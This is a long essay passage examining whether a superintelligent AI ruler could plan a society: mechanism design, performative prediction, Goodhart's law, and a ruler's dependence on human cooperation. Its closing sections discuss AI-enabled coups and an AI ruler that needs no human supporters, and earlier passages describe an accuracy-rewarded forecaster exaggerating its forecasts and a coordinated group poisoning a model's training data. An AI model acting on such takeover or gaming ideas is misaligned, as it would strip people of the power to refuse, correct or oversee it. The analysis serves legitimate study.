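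In the vote that the clinic won with 34%, the 33% who wanted the park preferred the tram to the clinic. If they had said they wanted the tram, it would have won. Under other voting rules, voters can gain from different lies. These lies may be hard to plan in a large election because voters don't know exactly how others will vote, but AI advisers with good forecasts would make it easier.

Private information also hinders ordinary sales. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Suppose the piano's value to each of them is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1,000 euros. Neither knows the other's value, and the two values are independent.

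Ideally, Peter would get the piano whenever he values it more than Erika does. Call the difference between their values g. Larger differences are less likely, with a density of 1 − g, so the average gain would be

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

That average includes the cases in which there is no sale and the gain is zero.

Now suppose Erika and Peter each write down a price, and if Peter's is higher, he buys the piano at the midpoint. Erika has a reason to ask for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. Peter bids low for the same reason. In one equilibrium, a seller who values the piano at w euros asks for 2w/3 + 250, and a buyer who values it at v euros offers about 2v/3 + 83, except in extreme cases where no sale could happen anyway. If the piano is worth €300 to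 Erika and €500 to Peter, she asks for €450 and he offers about €417. She keeps the piano, although a sale at €400 would have made them both better off.

In this equilibrium, they trade only if Peter values the piano by at least 1/4 more than Erika does. The average gain is

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of g(1 − g) dg = 9/64,

which is about 84% of 1/6. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

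Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules can do better in this example if both people are free to refuse and nobody else puts in money. More generally, under those two conditions, no rules can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more if the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap. The proof assumes that any value within each range is possible. If Erika's value could only be 1 or 4 and Peter's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would work perfectly.

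*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the gains from the sale can't cover the rewards both sides need to be honest. To make honesty safe for both of them, payments like those for the footbridge would give Erika what the piano is worth to Peter, while Peter would pay only what it is worth to Erika. Each would get the whole gain, so somebody else would have to supply the difference, which is 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this is the smallest subsidy that works.

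This result holds however intelligent the mediator is. If a superintelligence knows only what Erika and Peter tell it, whatever it does with their answers is a mechanism, and the theorem covers every mechanism. The theorem also covers private bargaining. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, applied a version of it to the kind of settlement between a polluter and a neighbour that Coase described. They found that even the best bargaining procedure tends to leave things too close to where they started.

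A ruler could avoid the loss by paying the subsidy, but that would require taxes. It could also force both sides to take part, which would leave some people worse off, or find out the values in some other way. A ruler that wanted to make money from the trade would do more harm than private haggling. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that a profit-maximizing broker allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which would cut the average gain to 1/12.

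This problem fades when many people buy and sell the same thing, so it matters less for bread than for pianos. It is more serious in one-off deals, such as the patents, labour contracts and mergers that Figueroa (2026) mentions in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. But real bargainers may lose more than they have to. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* examined about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale trade. More than half of the failed negotiations could have benefited both sides, and the failures wasted 12% to 23% of the possible gains. The theorem made little of this loss unavoidable, since the best possible mechanism would have captured nearly all the gains. An AI mediator that both sides trusted might therefore recover much of what these traders lost, using only what they told it.

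### Asking more than once

Even honest people may have too much to report. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) compared a planner that hears from everyone once with a system in which people respond to one another over several rounds.

Suppose a million people need flats, there are a million flats, and each person would accept only certain ones. If everyone sends the planner the name of one acceptable flat chosen at random, the planner may be able to house only about a thousandth of the people it could have housed with full information. With three rounds of short messages, the worst case improves to about one in 32. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

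With more rounds, a simple auction gets close to the best result. Every flat starts at a price of zero. In each round, everyone without a flat names one of the flats that suit them best at current prices. Each named flat goes to someone who named it, even if somebody else was holding it, and its price rises a little. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, and each message only has to name a flat.

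A powerful planner could allocate flats without the auction, because a full list of which of a million flats someone would accept takes only a million bits, about as much data as a small photograph. The result is a greater obstacle when people want combinations of things. Fifty goods can form more than a quadrillion combinations, and nobody could report a value for each. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that with 10,000 goods, one round of messages of any manageable length may achieve only about a tenth of the best total value, again ignoring constant factors. This limit applies even if no combination is worth more than the sum of its parts. In that case, a back-and-forth exchange can guarantee at least half of the best total, but it may take a great many rounds.

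These results support Hayek against a planner that sends everyone a single questionnaire, but not against Lange's planning board, which changed its prices and then watched what managers ordered. Dobzinski and colleagues acknowledge that a planner of this kind can gather information as well as a market by essentially simulating the market's back-and-forth. They leave open how well such a system could do if people answered dishonestly whenever lying benefited them.

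### Watching instead of asking

The problems in these theorems come from private information, so they might not apply to a ruler that could observe how much people value things. If it knew that the piano was worth €300 to Erika and €600 to Peter, it could suggest a price of €450, and both would agree without a subsidy or force.

Observation works best on physical facts. A camera can show whether a block of flats has a roof, and a satellite can measure a cotton field. Such sensors would have prevented many of the frauds that Harrison describes, because an AI could have checked the facts itself instead of taking a local party secretary's word. It would still have had to stop local officials from tampering with the sensors.

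People can also fake what a ruler sees. In 2015, a farmer in Uzbekistan told reporters that more than 500 people had left their work to glue cotton back onto plants along a road the prime minister was due to take. The prime minister took a different route, according to Asia-Plus (2015). The glued cotton might have fooled a visitor driving past once, but a ruler with satellite images of the harvest would know that the cotton had already been picked. People under constant observation would have to keep up the pretence all the time, which may take more effort than doing the work.

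It is much harder to see what people could do if they tried. Gregory and Harrison found that Soviet officials could make sure workers were at their posts but had little idea whether they were working as hard as they could. Attempts to define a normal amount of effort by technical standards failed. Workers and managers covered for one another, which took time away from production. An AI could measure every movement in a factory and compare it with thousands of others, so it would probably catch most ordinary slacking. It would have more trouble telling whether a researcher staring out of the window is thinking about work, or whether a nurse could be kind more often.

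People's wants are even harder to observe. To find out what the footbridge is worth to Carla, the AI could look at how often she walks the long way round to cross the river. Records from before anyone suggested a bridge would probably be good evidence. But once she knows that her walks affect her bill, she can distort them as she could any other report. She might stay away from the river for a month to save 80. She is less likely to do so the more she would miss the walks, so observation gives better evidence than words when pretending means giving up something people value.

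The AI could instead ignore Carla's behaviour and estimate what the bridge is worth to her from the behaviour of people like her. She would then gain nothing by changing her route, for the same reason that she gained nothing by lying under Clarke and Groves's scheme. But the estimate would be wrong for anyone unusual. If Carla's sister lives across the river, the bridge may be worth far more to Carla than to her neighbours. The AI would have to either ignore this or, by taking it into account, give her a reason to hide it.

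The ratchet effect could also return under constant observation. If the joiner tries his faster way of making tables and it works, the AI will see this at once and may raise his target permanently. Unless he trusts the AI to let him keep some of the benefit, he is better off never trying the faster method, and the AI will never see it.

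## Whether a ruler can predict people who react to its plans

Even if everyone told the city's AI the truth, it would know only how things stand today. A plan also depends on what people will do tomorrow, and they may do something different once they hear the plan. If the AI warned of a bread shortage, people might fill their freezers and bring the shortage on early. Social scientists use the term *reflexivity* for cases where a prediction or plan about people changes what those people do. This happens with traffic forecasts, because drivers change their routes in response, but not with forecasts of storms.

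In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so make itself wrong. He also argued that a forecaster with a monopoly has more influence than several competing ones. If he was right, the problem would be worst for a single ruler.

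### Forecasts that survive being published

Suppose the AI forecasts each morning what share of drivers will cross the river by the north bridge. The busier it says the bridge will be, the more drivers avoid it. If it forecasts a share p, the share who actually use the bridge is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the AI forecasts that 90% of drivers will use the bridge, only 36% do, and if it forecasts 36%, about 68% do. A forecast p comes true only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so the only accurate forecast is 56.25%.

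Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions. Their argument can be pictured as a square with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. People's response is a line that starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The proof needs people's response to be continuous, so that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

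A correct forecast may exist without anyone knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

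On the bridge, the AI could find the right forecast by trial and error. If it starts at 90% and each morning forecasts whatever happened the day before, its forecasts run 90%, 36%, 68%, 49%, 61% and so on. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, and after ten corrections the forecast is within about a fifth of a percentage point of the right one. But if drivers reacted twice as strongly, each error would be 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the forecasts would move further from the right one each day.

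Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same process in machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Engineers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining a model on new data, but the model's own predictions helped to produce those data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if

ε < γ/β.

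ε measures how much people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model, and γ measures how sharply the penalty for error rises around the best model. Each round, the distance from the resting point shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so εβ/γ corresponds to the 0.6 in the bridge example.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

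Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at the low rate and a 30% chance at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. Forecasts of 10% and 30% would each prove correct, so the bank can't use accuracy to choose between them, although the applicant would much prefer the first.

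Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. If savers believe the AI, its forecast may come true whether it announces that everyone will withdraw their money or that nobody will. In such cases the AI chooses the outcome by forecasting it, so it needs a goal as well as a good model.

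Rewarding the AI for accuracy could give it a reason to exaggerate. To adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose a pupil's chance of passing an exam is 0.6 + 0.2p when the AI publicly gives her a chance of p. The honest forecast is 75%, which makes her real chance 75%. But if the AI is penalised by the square of its error, its expected penalty is lowest when it forecasts about 83%, which raises her real chance to about 77%. Overstating her chance adds to the penalty, but making the result less uncertain reduces it by more. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points* describes both effects.

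Now suppose Carla enjoys proving the AI wrong. If it tells her she will take the north bridge, she takes the south one, and vice versa, so no definite forecast she hears can come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply, because her response jumps from one bridge to the other. If the AI instead gives each bridge a 50% chance, she may toss a coin, which would make the forecast right.

Carla might be more stubborn, and go north whenever the AI puts the chance that she will go north at 50% or less, and south whenever it says more. The AI could then switch at random between saying 50% and saying slightly more than 50%. She would go north on half the days, so its forecasts would be right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise can always learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, however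 abruptly people react to them. But the forecast is almost no help in predicting which bridge Carla will use on Tuesday.

Perdomo gives an example in which such a forecast is the worst one available. An event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if the forecast is higher. Forecasts close to 50% can match outcomes, but the event is then about as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecast of 0% would be wrong only 1% of the time.

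All this applies only to forecasts that people hear. The AI might predict Carla's behavior accurately if it wrote down its forecast and didn't show it to her.

### Patterns that break when a ruler relies on them

People react to what the AI does, even if it announces no forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model can forecast the economy well from one quarter to the next and still be useless for judging a new policy. The model's equations summarise how people decide what to buy, invest or charge, but those decisions depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

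One of his examples is household spending, which depends on the income people expect over the long run. Suppose people spend 90 cents of every extra euro they expect to keep receiving, but only 10 cents of a euro they expect to receive once. If most past pay rises were permanent, the AI will conclude from its records that people spend nearly all of any increase. It might then send everyone a single payment of €1,000 to help the shops, expecting them to spend about €900, but they would spend only €100. The records were accurate, but they mostly described permanent pay rises rather than single payments.

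The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in the 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had followed incomes most reliably. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that those the banks had chosen seemed to fare worst. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that July, he joked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line based on limited observation, but it became known as Goodhart's law. The Soviet flats without roofs are an example, because the number of finished flats was a fair measure of building until officials' bonuses depended on it.

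Goodhart says his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is rather more general, because the authorities may change their behaviour too. An official who has announced a target has a reason to overlook cheating that makes it appear to have been met.

Neither argument shows that reactions are unpredictable. Lucas objected to treating people's habits as fixed, so an AI that modelled their aims and expectations could avoid the mistake about the €1,000. It could also learn from experience how people react to its forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) finds that this is sometimes possible, provided somebody recorded the earlier forecasts along with what happened. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, varying the forecasts at random can make it possible. Otherwise the AI may not be able to tell whether pupils failed because it had forecast failure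 or because they were struggling anyway. An AI that varied its forecasts this way would be experimenting on the pupils, some of whom would get a discouraging forecast by chance.

### Future discoveries and small errors

Karl Popper argued more generally, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will only discover later, since predicting it would mean already knowing it. He applied this argument to calculating machines as well as to human scientists.

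The argument does rule out detailed plans for a society that an AI ruler's own discoveries will transform, because the AI can't know today what it will discover next year. The faster it makes discoveries, the sooner its long-term plans will go out of date.

But Popper himself said that his argument didn't rule out every kind of social prediction. An AI might predict what human scientists will discover if it has already discovered it. It might predict that batteries will get cheaper without knowing what will make them cheaper. It might also predict how many children will start school in five years, since that hardly depends on new knowledge. A ruler could also delay releasing its discoveries until it had studied their effects, although this wouldn't help with discoveries that people and other AIs made without telling it.

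Forecasts can also fail because small errors grow. Suppose the AI's initial measurement of the city is wrong by one part in a million, and the error doubles every day. After 20 days, the error is as large as the quantity it is predicting. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days. Fashions and rumours might behave like this because people copy each other, though not everything in a city does.

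For example, two new songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%, so a forecast made at the start is of little use. But if the first song has 60 of the first 100 downloads, there is about a 95% chance that its final share will be between 50% and 70%. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) found a similar pattern in data from an experimental music market. Social influence made the winners harder to predict before downloads began, but could make them easier to predict very soon afterward.

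The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a working paper by Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School, who thinks AI planners will fail because they lack data. He says AI can't predict a coin toss, and that predicting whether two people will fall in love might require knowing about their childhoods and that morning's weather. He also cites a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did "only slightly better" than chance.

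The result of that challenge is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about individuals, but it shows only what those teams could do with the data they had. An observing ruler would know much more, such as which parent had quarrelled with the boss yesterday. Sunstein concedes that AI could predict even very complex events if it knew everything about everything, and that with less knowledge it might still give accurate ranges of probability, though he thinks some of those ranges will always be wide. His argument is therefore strongest against the fast ruler. Reflexivity is a different problem, because even with complete data about Carla, the AI couldn't truthfully tell her which bridge she will take.

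### When better optimisation gives worse results

Trivedi and colleagues, who described the phantom restaurant bookings, argue that greater intelligence can make the problem worse. They call optimisation *self-undermining* when a change that improves an AI's results on past data makes its results worse once it acts among people who adapt. In symbols, the condition is

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

where J_train is the AI's score on past data, J_deploy is its score in use, and ∇ gives the direction in which each score rises fastest. When the product is negative, a step in the best direction for the first score lowers the second.

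Suppose the AI notices that smugglers prefer the north bridge and moves inspectors there. According to past records, each extra inspector should catch three more smugglers a week. But each extra inspector also leads five smugglers a week who would otherwise have been caught to switch to another route. An AI relying on the records would therefore send more inspectors, even though each one reduces the weekly catch by two.

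Trivedi and colleagues expect three limits to stop an AI from avoiding this by predicting how everyone will adapt:

- *Novelty*: no past data can show what happens when this AI operates on a large scale among people who know it exists.
- *Reflexivity*: people who expect the AI to predict them may change their behaviour for that reason.
- *Combinatorial explosion*: the number of possible joint reactions grows too fast to model. If 300 people each choose between two options, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

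The third limit matters less than it seems, because a forecaster seldom needs every combination. To predict traffic on the bridge, the AI only has to know how many of the 300 people will cross it. The first limit is more serious. A trial in one district would help, but people there might behave differently once the same ruler governed the whole city.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable AI could simply model everyone. They point out that decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets, because traders act on any pattern they find until it disappears. This is good evidence about competing traders but weaker evidence about a ruler, which can change the rules of the market and doesn't need to make a profit at anyone's expense.

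Trivedi and colleagues also answer people who would prefer one well-aligned optimiser to many interacting AIs that might collude or race one another to the bottom. They accept that groups of AIs can fail in these ways, but object that a single optimiser would still have to interact with people, institutions and other algorithms. If its designers ignore how these will react, they will discover the reactions only once the optimiser is in use. And if its goals are slightly wrong, there will be no rival to check it.

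This is a position paper with a sketch of a proof. The proof assumes that other people's adaptations hurt the AI's results, and then shows that if the adaptations are large enough, the harm outweighs the AI's gains. Smugglers' adaptations will often hurt a ruler's results, but drivers who avoid a crowded bridge help a ruler that wants traffic to flow. The criticism is also aimed at AI trained as if the world would not respond to it. A superintelligence trained among people who adapt to it might do much better, though what it could learn beforehand would still be limited.

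### Playing against a machine whose code you can read

In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) claims to prove that under certain conditions no superhuman AI can exist. He defines an AI as superhuman if it beats a representative person in at least one game, never loses to that person in any game, and never plays below the human average. A player wins by getting a higher payoff than the opponent over repeated matches in which they swap roles.

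His proof uses the *centipede game*. In one version, two players alternate for up to ten turns, each choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. If someone stops at turn t, that player gets t + 1 points and the other gets t − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12. At turn 10, stopping earns 11 instead of 10, so a player who cares only about points will stop. The other player can foresee this and will stop at turn 9 to get 10 points instead of 9. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player stops at turn 1 and gets 2 points. In experiments with games of this type, most people let the game continue for a while and earn much more.

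An AI that usually stops at once therefore does worse than the average human. But if it plans to continue, a person who can read its code knows when it will stop. If it plans to stop at turn 8, she can stop at turn 7 and get 8 points while the AI gets 6. Ismail's proof also covers an AI that chooses at random.

The result assumes that people can read the AI's strategy at any point, that they respond to it in the way that earns them the most, and that the AI can't copy or model their minds well enough to predict them. Ismail says the proof fails if any of these assumptions is false. A real ruler might keep its code secret and build good models of its subjects. Even if people could read the code, they might be unable to work out what a superintelligence would do.

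Ismail's measure of success is also a problem, because a ruler can govern well without ending up with more points than each of its citizens. The AI that lost by 6 to 8 still got three times what it would have got by stopping at once. The proof is more useful as advice to citizens, and Ismail uses it to recommend that AI research be widely accessible and that no AI have access to people's brains.

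### Steering without predicting everyone

The ruler's best reply is that it doesn't need to predict each person. Suppose each of the city's million people has a 1% chance of needing a hospital bed on a given day, independently of the others. The AI can't say who will need one, but planners can prepare for the total, which will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

Averages are reliable only while people's surprises cancel out. If a rumour about poisoned water doubles everyone's chance of going to hospital, the city will need about 20,000 beds. People can also coordinate on purpose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that adds a rare mark, such as an unusual phrase, to its members' data and always pairs it with the result the group wants. If the group makes up a share α of the population and the mark otherwise occurs with frequency ξ, an AI that learns as well as possible from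 the data will give the desired answer to marked cases with a probability of at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If 1% of people join and the mark otherwise appears in one case in a thousand, the probability is at least 90%. A superintelligence might notice the trick and discard the marked data, but it would then have to distinguish a coordinated group from people who really are unusual.

The AI could also keep its plans secret. If it expects a bread shortage, it can quietly buy flour instead of issuing a warning. This works best for a single action. If the AI buys flour before every shortage, bakers will learn to watch its purchases and hoard when it buys. Even when secrecy works, people can't plan around or contest decisions they don't know about.

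The most promising method is to correct mistakes quickly. A ruler that sees the traffic every minute can adjust its forecast or a toll without knowing why drivers behave as they do. When drivers reacted so strongly that each error was 1.2 times the last, moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest result would have made each error a tenth of the one before. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a related result for machine learning. If some part of what the model predicts stays the same whatever the model does, retraining with suitable restraints converges on the direction of that part, even if the model's influence on people is much stronger.

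Feedback works less well when it arrives late or when many people respond to the same signal. If nurses take three years to train, the AI will learn only after three years whether it trained too many. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on how automatic devices on an electricity grid could all react to a price at once and then all withdraw, making demand swing up and down. The AI also can't undo some mistakes, such as flooding a valley behind a dam.

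Quick correction can also leave the ruler satisfied with a bad result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces always fit its predictions. The bank that forecasts a 30% risk, charges the high rate and then sees 30% of its borrowers default has no error to correct. If it offered the low rate to some of the people it had judged too risky, it would learn that only 10% of them default at that rate.

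## Whether a ruler's orders would be carried out

Even an AI that foresaw exactly how people would react to its plans would need someone to carry them out. Even the best plan for supplying a city with bread fails if the bakers stay at home. Human rulers have always had this problem, and several writers have concluded that a ruler has only as much power as other people are willing to give.

### Borrowed eyes and hands

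In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. He needs other people's eyes to spy on his subjects and other people's hands to beat them. If everyone stopped obeying him, he would fall without being attacked. La Boétie thought people obeyed partly because they profited. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred, and so on until millions of people would lose something if the tyrant fell.

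Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

La Boétie made disobedience sound too easy. Suppose the police can arrest 1,000 people a day. If ten bakers refuse to work, the police can arrest them all, but if 100,000 people refuse, each has only a 1% chance of arrest that day. Everyone might be willing to join a refusal that large, but nobody is willing to be among the first ten. Hume allowed for this when he wrote that a ruler's power rests partly on what people presume others think.

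In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which is what people can do by acting together, from violence, which is what someone can do with weapons. She argued that governments had always been far better armed than their people, but that this helped them only while soldiers obeyed. In the Hungarian Revolution, for example, the weapons changed hands within hours.

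One of Arendt's examples was Denmark under German occupation. Bernstein recounts in *Violence* that Danes refused to help the Nazis round up Jews, warned the Jews to hide, and organised fishing boats to take them to Sweden. But Sweden was only a short crossing away. Arendt thought that Gandhi's non-violent resistance would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of Britain. People can refuse to help a ruler, but they can't always stop the ruler from hurting them.

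### Whom a ruler has to pay

A ruler depends on some supporters more than others. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) calls the people whose support keeps a ruler in office the *winning coalition*, and everyone with a chance of joining it the *selectorate*. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

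Suppose a ruler of a million people has $10 million to spend. He can spend it on a waterworks worth $50 to each person, or give it to his supporters. If he needs 100 supporters, each can get $100,000, so they will prefer the cash. If he needs 500,000, each would get only $20, so they will prefer the waterworks. This is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rulers with small coalitions to hand out favours, and rulers with large ones to provide things that benefit everyone.

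A ruler who needs only a few supporters and can choose them from many people can also replace them easily. A general who defects may have no place under the next ruler, so he stays loyal even if the country is doing badly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that leaders who produce poverty keep their jobs much longer than those who make their countries richer.

An AI ruler that needed no supporters would have a winning coalition of zero. The theory assumes that rulers mainly want to stay in office, and this one could stay there without giving anyone anything. But if it wanted to build the waterworks, it could do so without first bribing a hundred generals. A good ruler and a bad one would both be freer to do what they wanted, so the result would depend on the AI's goals.

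### What a feared ruler cannot find out

In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest, apparently expecting applause. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the *dictator's dilemma* in 1998: the more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to criticise him, so he knows less about his support and has more reason to feel insecure.

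*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this reasoning with a model. In the model, a popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them more often under a more repressive regime, but repression also makes it easier for him to mobilise his security forces, and mobilising them always keeps him in power. Suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and his opponents will rise against a ruler who has not mobilised only if they think there is more than a 40% chance that he is unpopular.

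| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of what power is worth to him | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 68% | 80% | He does nothing and nobody rises |
| Moderate | 50% | 46% | 60% | He takes the risk, his opponents rise, and he falls 54% of the time |
| High | 90% | 32% | 20% | He always mobilises and survives |

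So Wintrobe was only partly right. Moving from low to moderate repression puts this ruler in more danger after people cheer him. At high repression he is safe again, though only by sending out his forces even when there is no threat. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly free elections can ease the dilemma, because a win may convince opponents that the ruler really is popular.

AI doesn't automatically solve the information problem. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened people leave less useful information in the data a government uses to train its AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), censorship software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from when people censor themselves or invent puns and code words. A government could use posts from abroad instead, though these might not contain the newest local code words.

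*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that the AI would also have difficulty deciding how suspicious to be. Suppose 1,000 of the city's million people plan to defy an order, and the AI flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If it is less suspicious, it will anger fewer innocent people but miss more of those who plan to disobey. A superintelligence with better data could reduce both errors. A ruler that could defeat any revolt could survive without knowing how popular it was, but it would still need honest complaints to learn whether people were living well.

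### Orders that change on the way down

Orders can also fail because of the people who pass them on. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that officials at each level bend instructions towards their own aims, so the top of a large organisation gets much less than it asked for. His fellow economist Oliver Williamson put a similar idea into a formula in 1967. If each level carries out a fraction α of what the level above intended, an organisation with n levels carries out

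A = α^(n − 1).

If each handover preserves 90% of an order's content (α = 90%), an order passed down through eight levels, with seven handovers, keeps 0.9^7 of its content, or about 48%. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes an experiment Williamson used as an illustration, in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. The first drawing was an owl and the last was recognisably a cat. This kind of distortion can happen even when everyone is loyal, though Williamson thought disloyalty made it worse.

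An AI could shorten the chain of command. Suppose 90% of an order survives each handover from one level to the next. If every supervisor manages ten people, directing a million workers takes seven levels, or six handovers, and about 53% of each order survives. If every supervisor can manage a hundred, it takes four levels, or three handovers, and about 73% survives. An AI that could speak to every worker itself would need only one handover, so 90% would survive.

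The ruler could also check the results and repeat any orders that failed. If each attempt succeeds 48% of the time, about 73% of orders will have succeeded after two attempts and 86% after three. But this works only if the orders failed because someone misunderstood them. Repeating an order won't help if the joiner understood it and doesn't want to make sixty chairs.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. They call an organisation uncontrollable when the people at the top know too little to work out what has gone wrong, and so can't repair it. If control fluctuates at random and can't be recovered once it is lost, an organisation that lasts long enough may well lose it. But that could take longer than any ruler cares about, and an AI with its own sensors might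 always know enough to work out what has gone wrong.

### More problems than responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what anything needs in order to keep something else under control. His *law of requisite variety* concerns the number of different disturbances that can occur, the number of different responses available and the number of different outcomes that result. If no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

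outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses.

Suppose the city's buses can break down in 12 ways and the garage can do 3 kinds of repair. There will be at least 4 different outcomes, and only one of them is a working bus, so the garage can't fix every breakdown. To fix them all, it would need 12 kinds of repair and a way to tell the 12 faults apart.

A superintelligent ruler might think of many possible responses, but if it can only change taxes and send police, it still has few ways to act. It doesn't need a separate response to everything people do, though. If some bus drivers stay at home, it may only need to know how many replacements to send.

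The ruler can meet Ashby's requirement by letting people deal with problems themselves, which adds their responses to its own. It can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by imposing a curfew so that a million people with different plans for the evening all stay home.

### How Soviet peasants resisted

In the winter of 1929–30, Stalin's government pushed peasants into collective farms. By 1 March, officials reported that more than half of peasant households had joined, though some of these farms existed only on paper. In *Peasant Rebels under Stalin* (1996), the historian Lynne Viola cites secret police records of 13,754 mass disturbances in 1930, with almost 2.5 million participants. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over.

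Stalin blamed overzealous local officials and let people leave the collective farms. By the summer, fewer than a quarter of households remained. But the government soon resumed the pressure, and by 1937 more than 90% had joined. The number of cattle fell from about 70 million in 1928 to about 38 million in 1933, because peasants killed some and others starved.

Mass refusal delayed the government but didn't defeat it. The government gained control of the farms and took their grain even while millions of people starved, but it didn't get the productive modern farming it had promised.

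### A ruler that needs hardly anyone

All these arguments assume that a ruler depends on people, but an AI ruler might not. It could act through millions of machines, whereas La Boétie's tyrant had only his own two hands. In 1969, Arendt thought that only robot soldiers, which would eliminate the human factor, could change violence's dependence on power. The Hannah Arendt Center (2013) saw drones as early versions of such soldiers, although people still controlled drones at the time.

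Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power among many people. If AI systems could replace all of them, a ruler would no longer need their support, and strikes might achieve nothing. This assumes AI that can do physical work as well as office work. Until machines can run and repair their own power stations, a few thousand engineers could still cause serious disruption.

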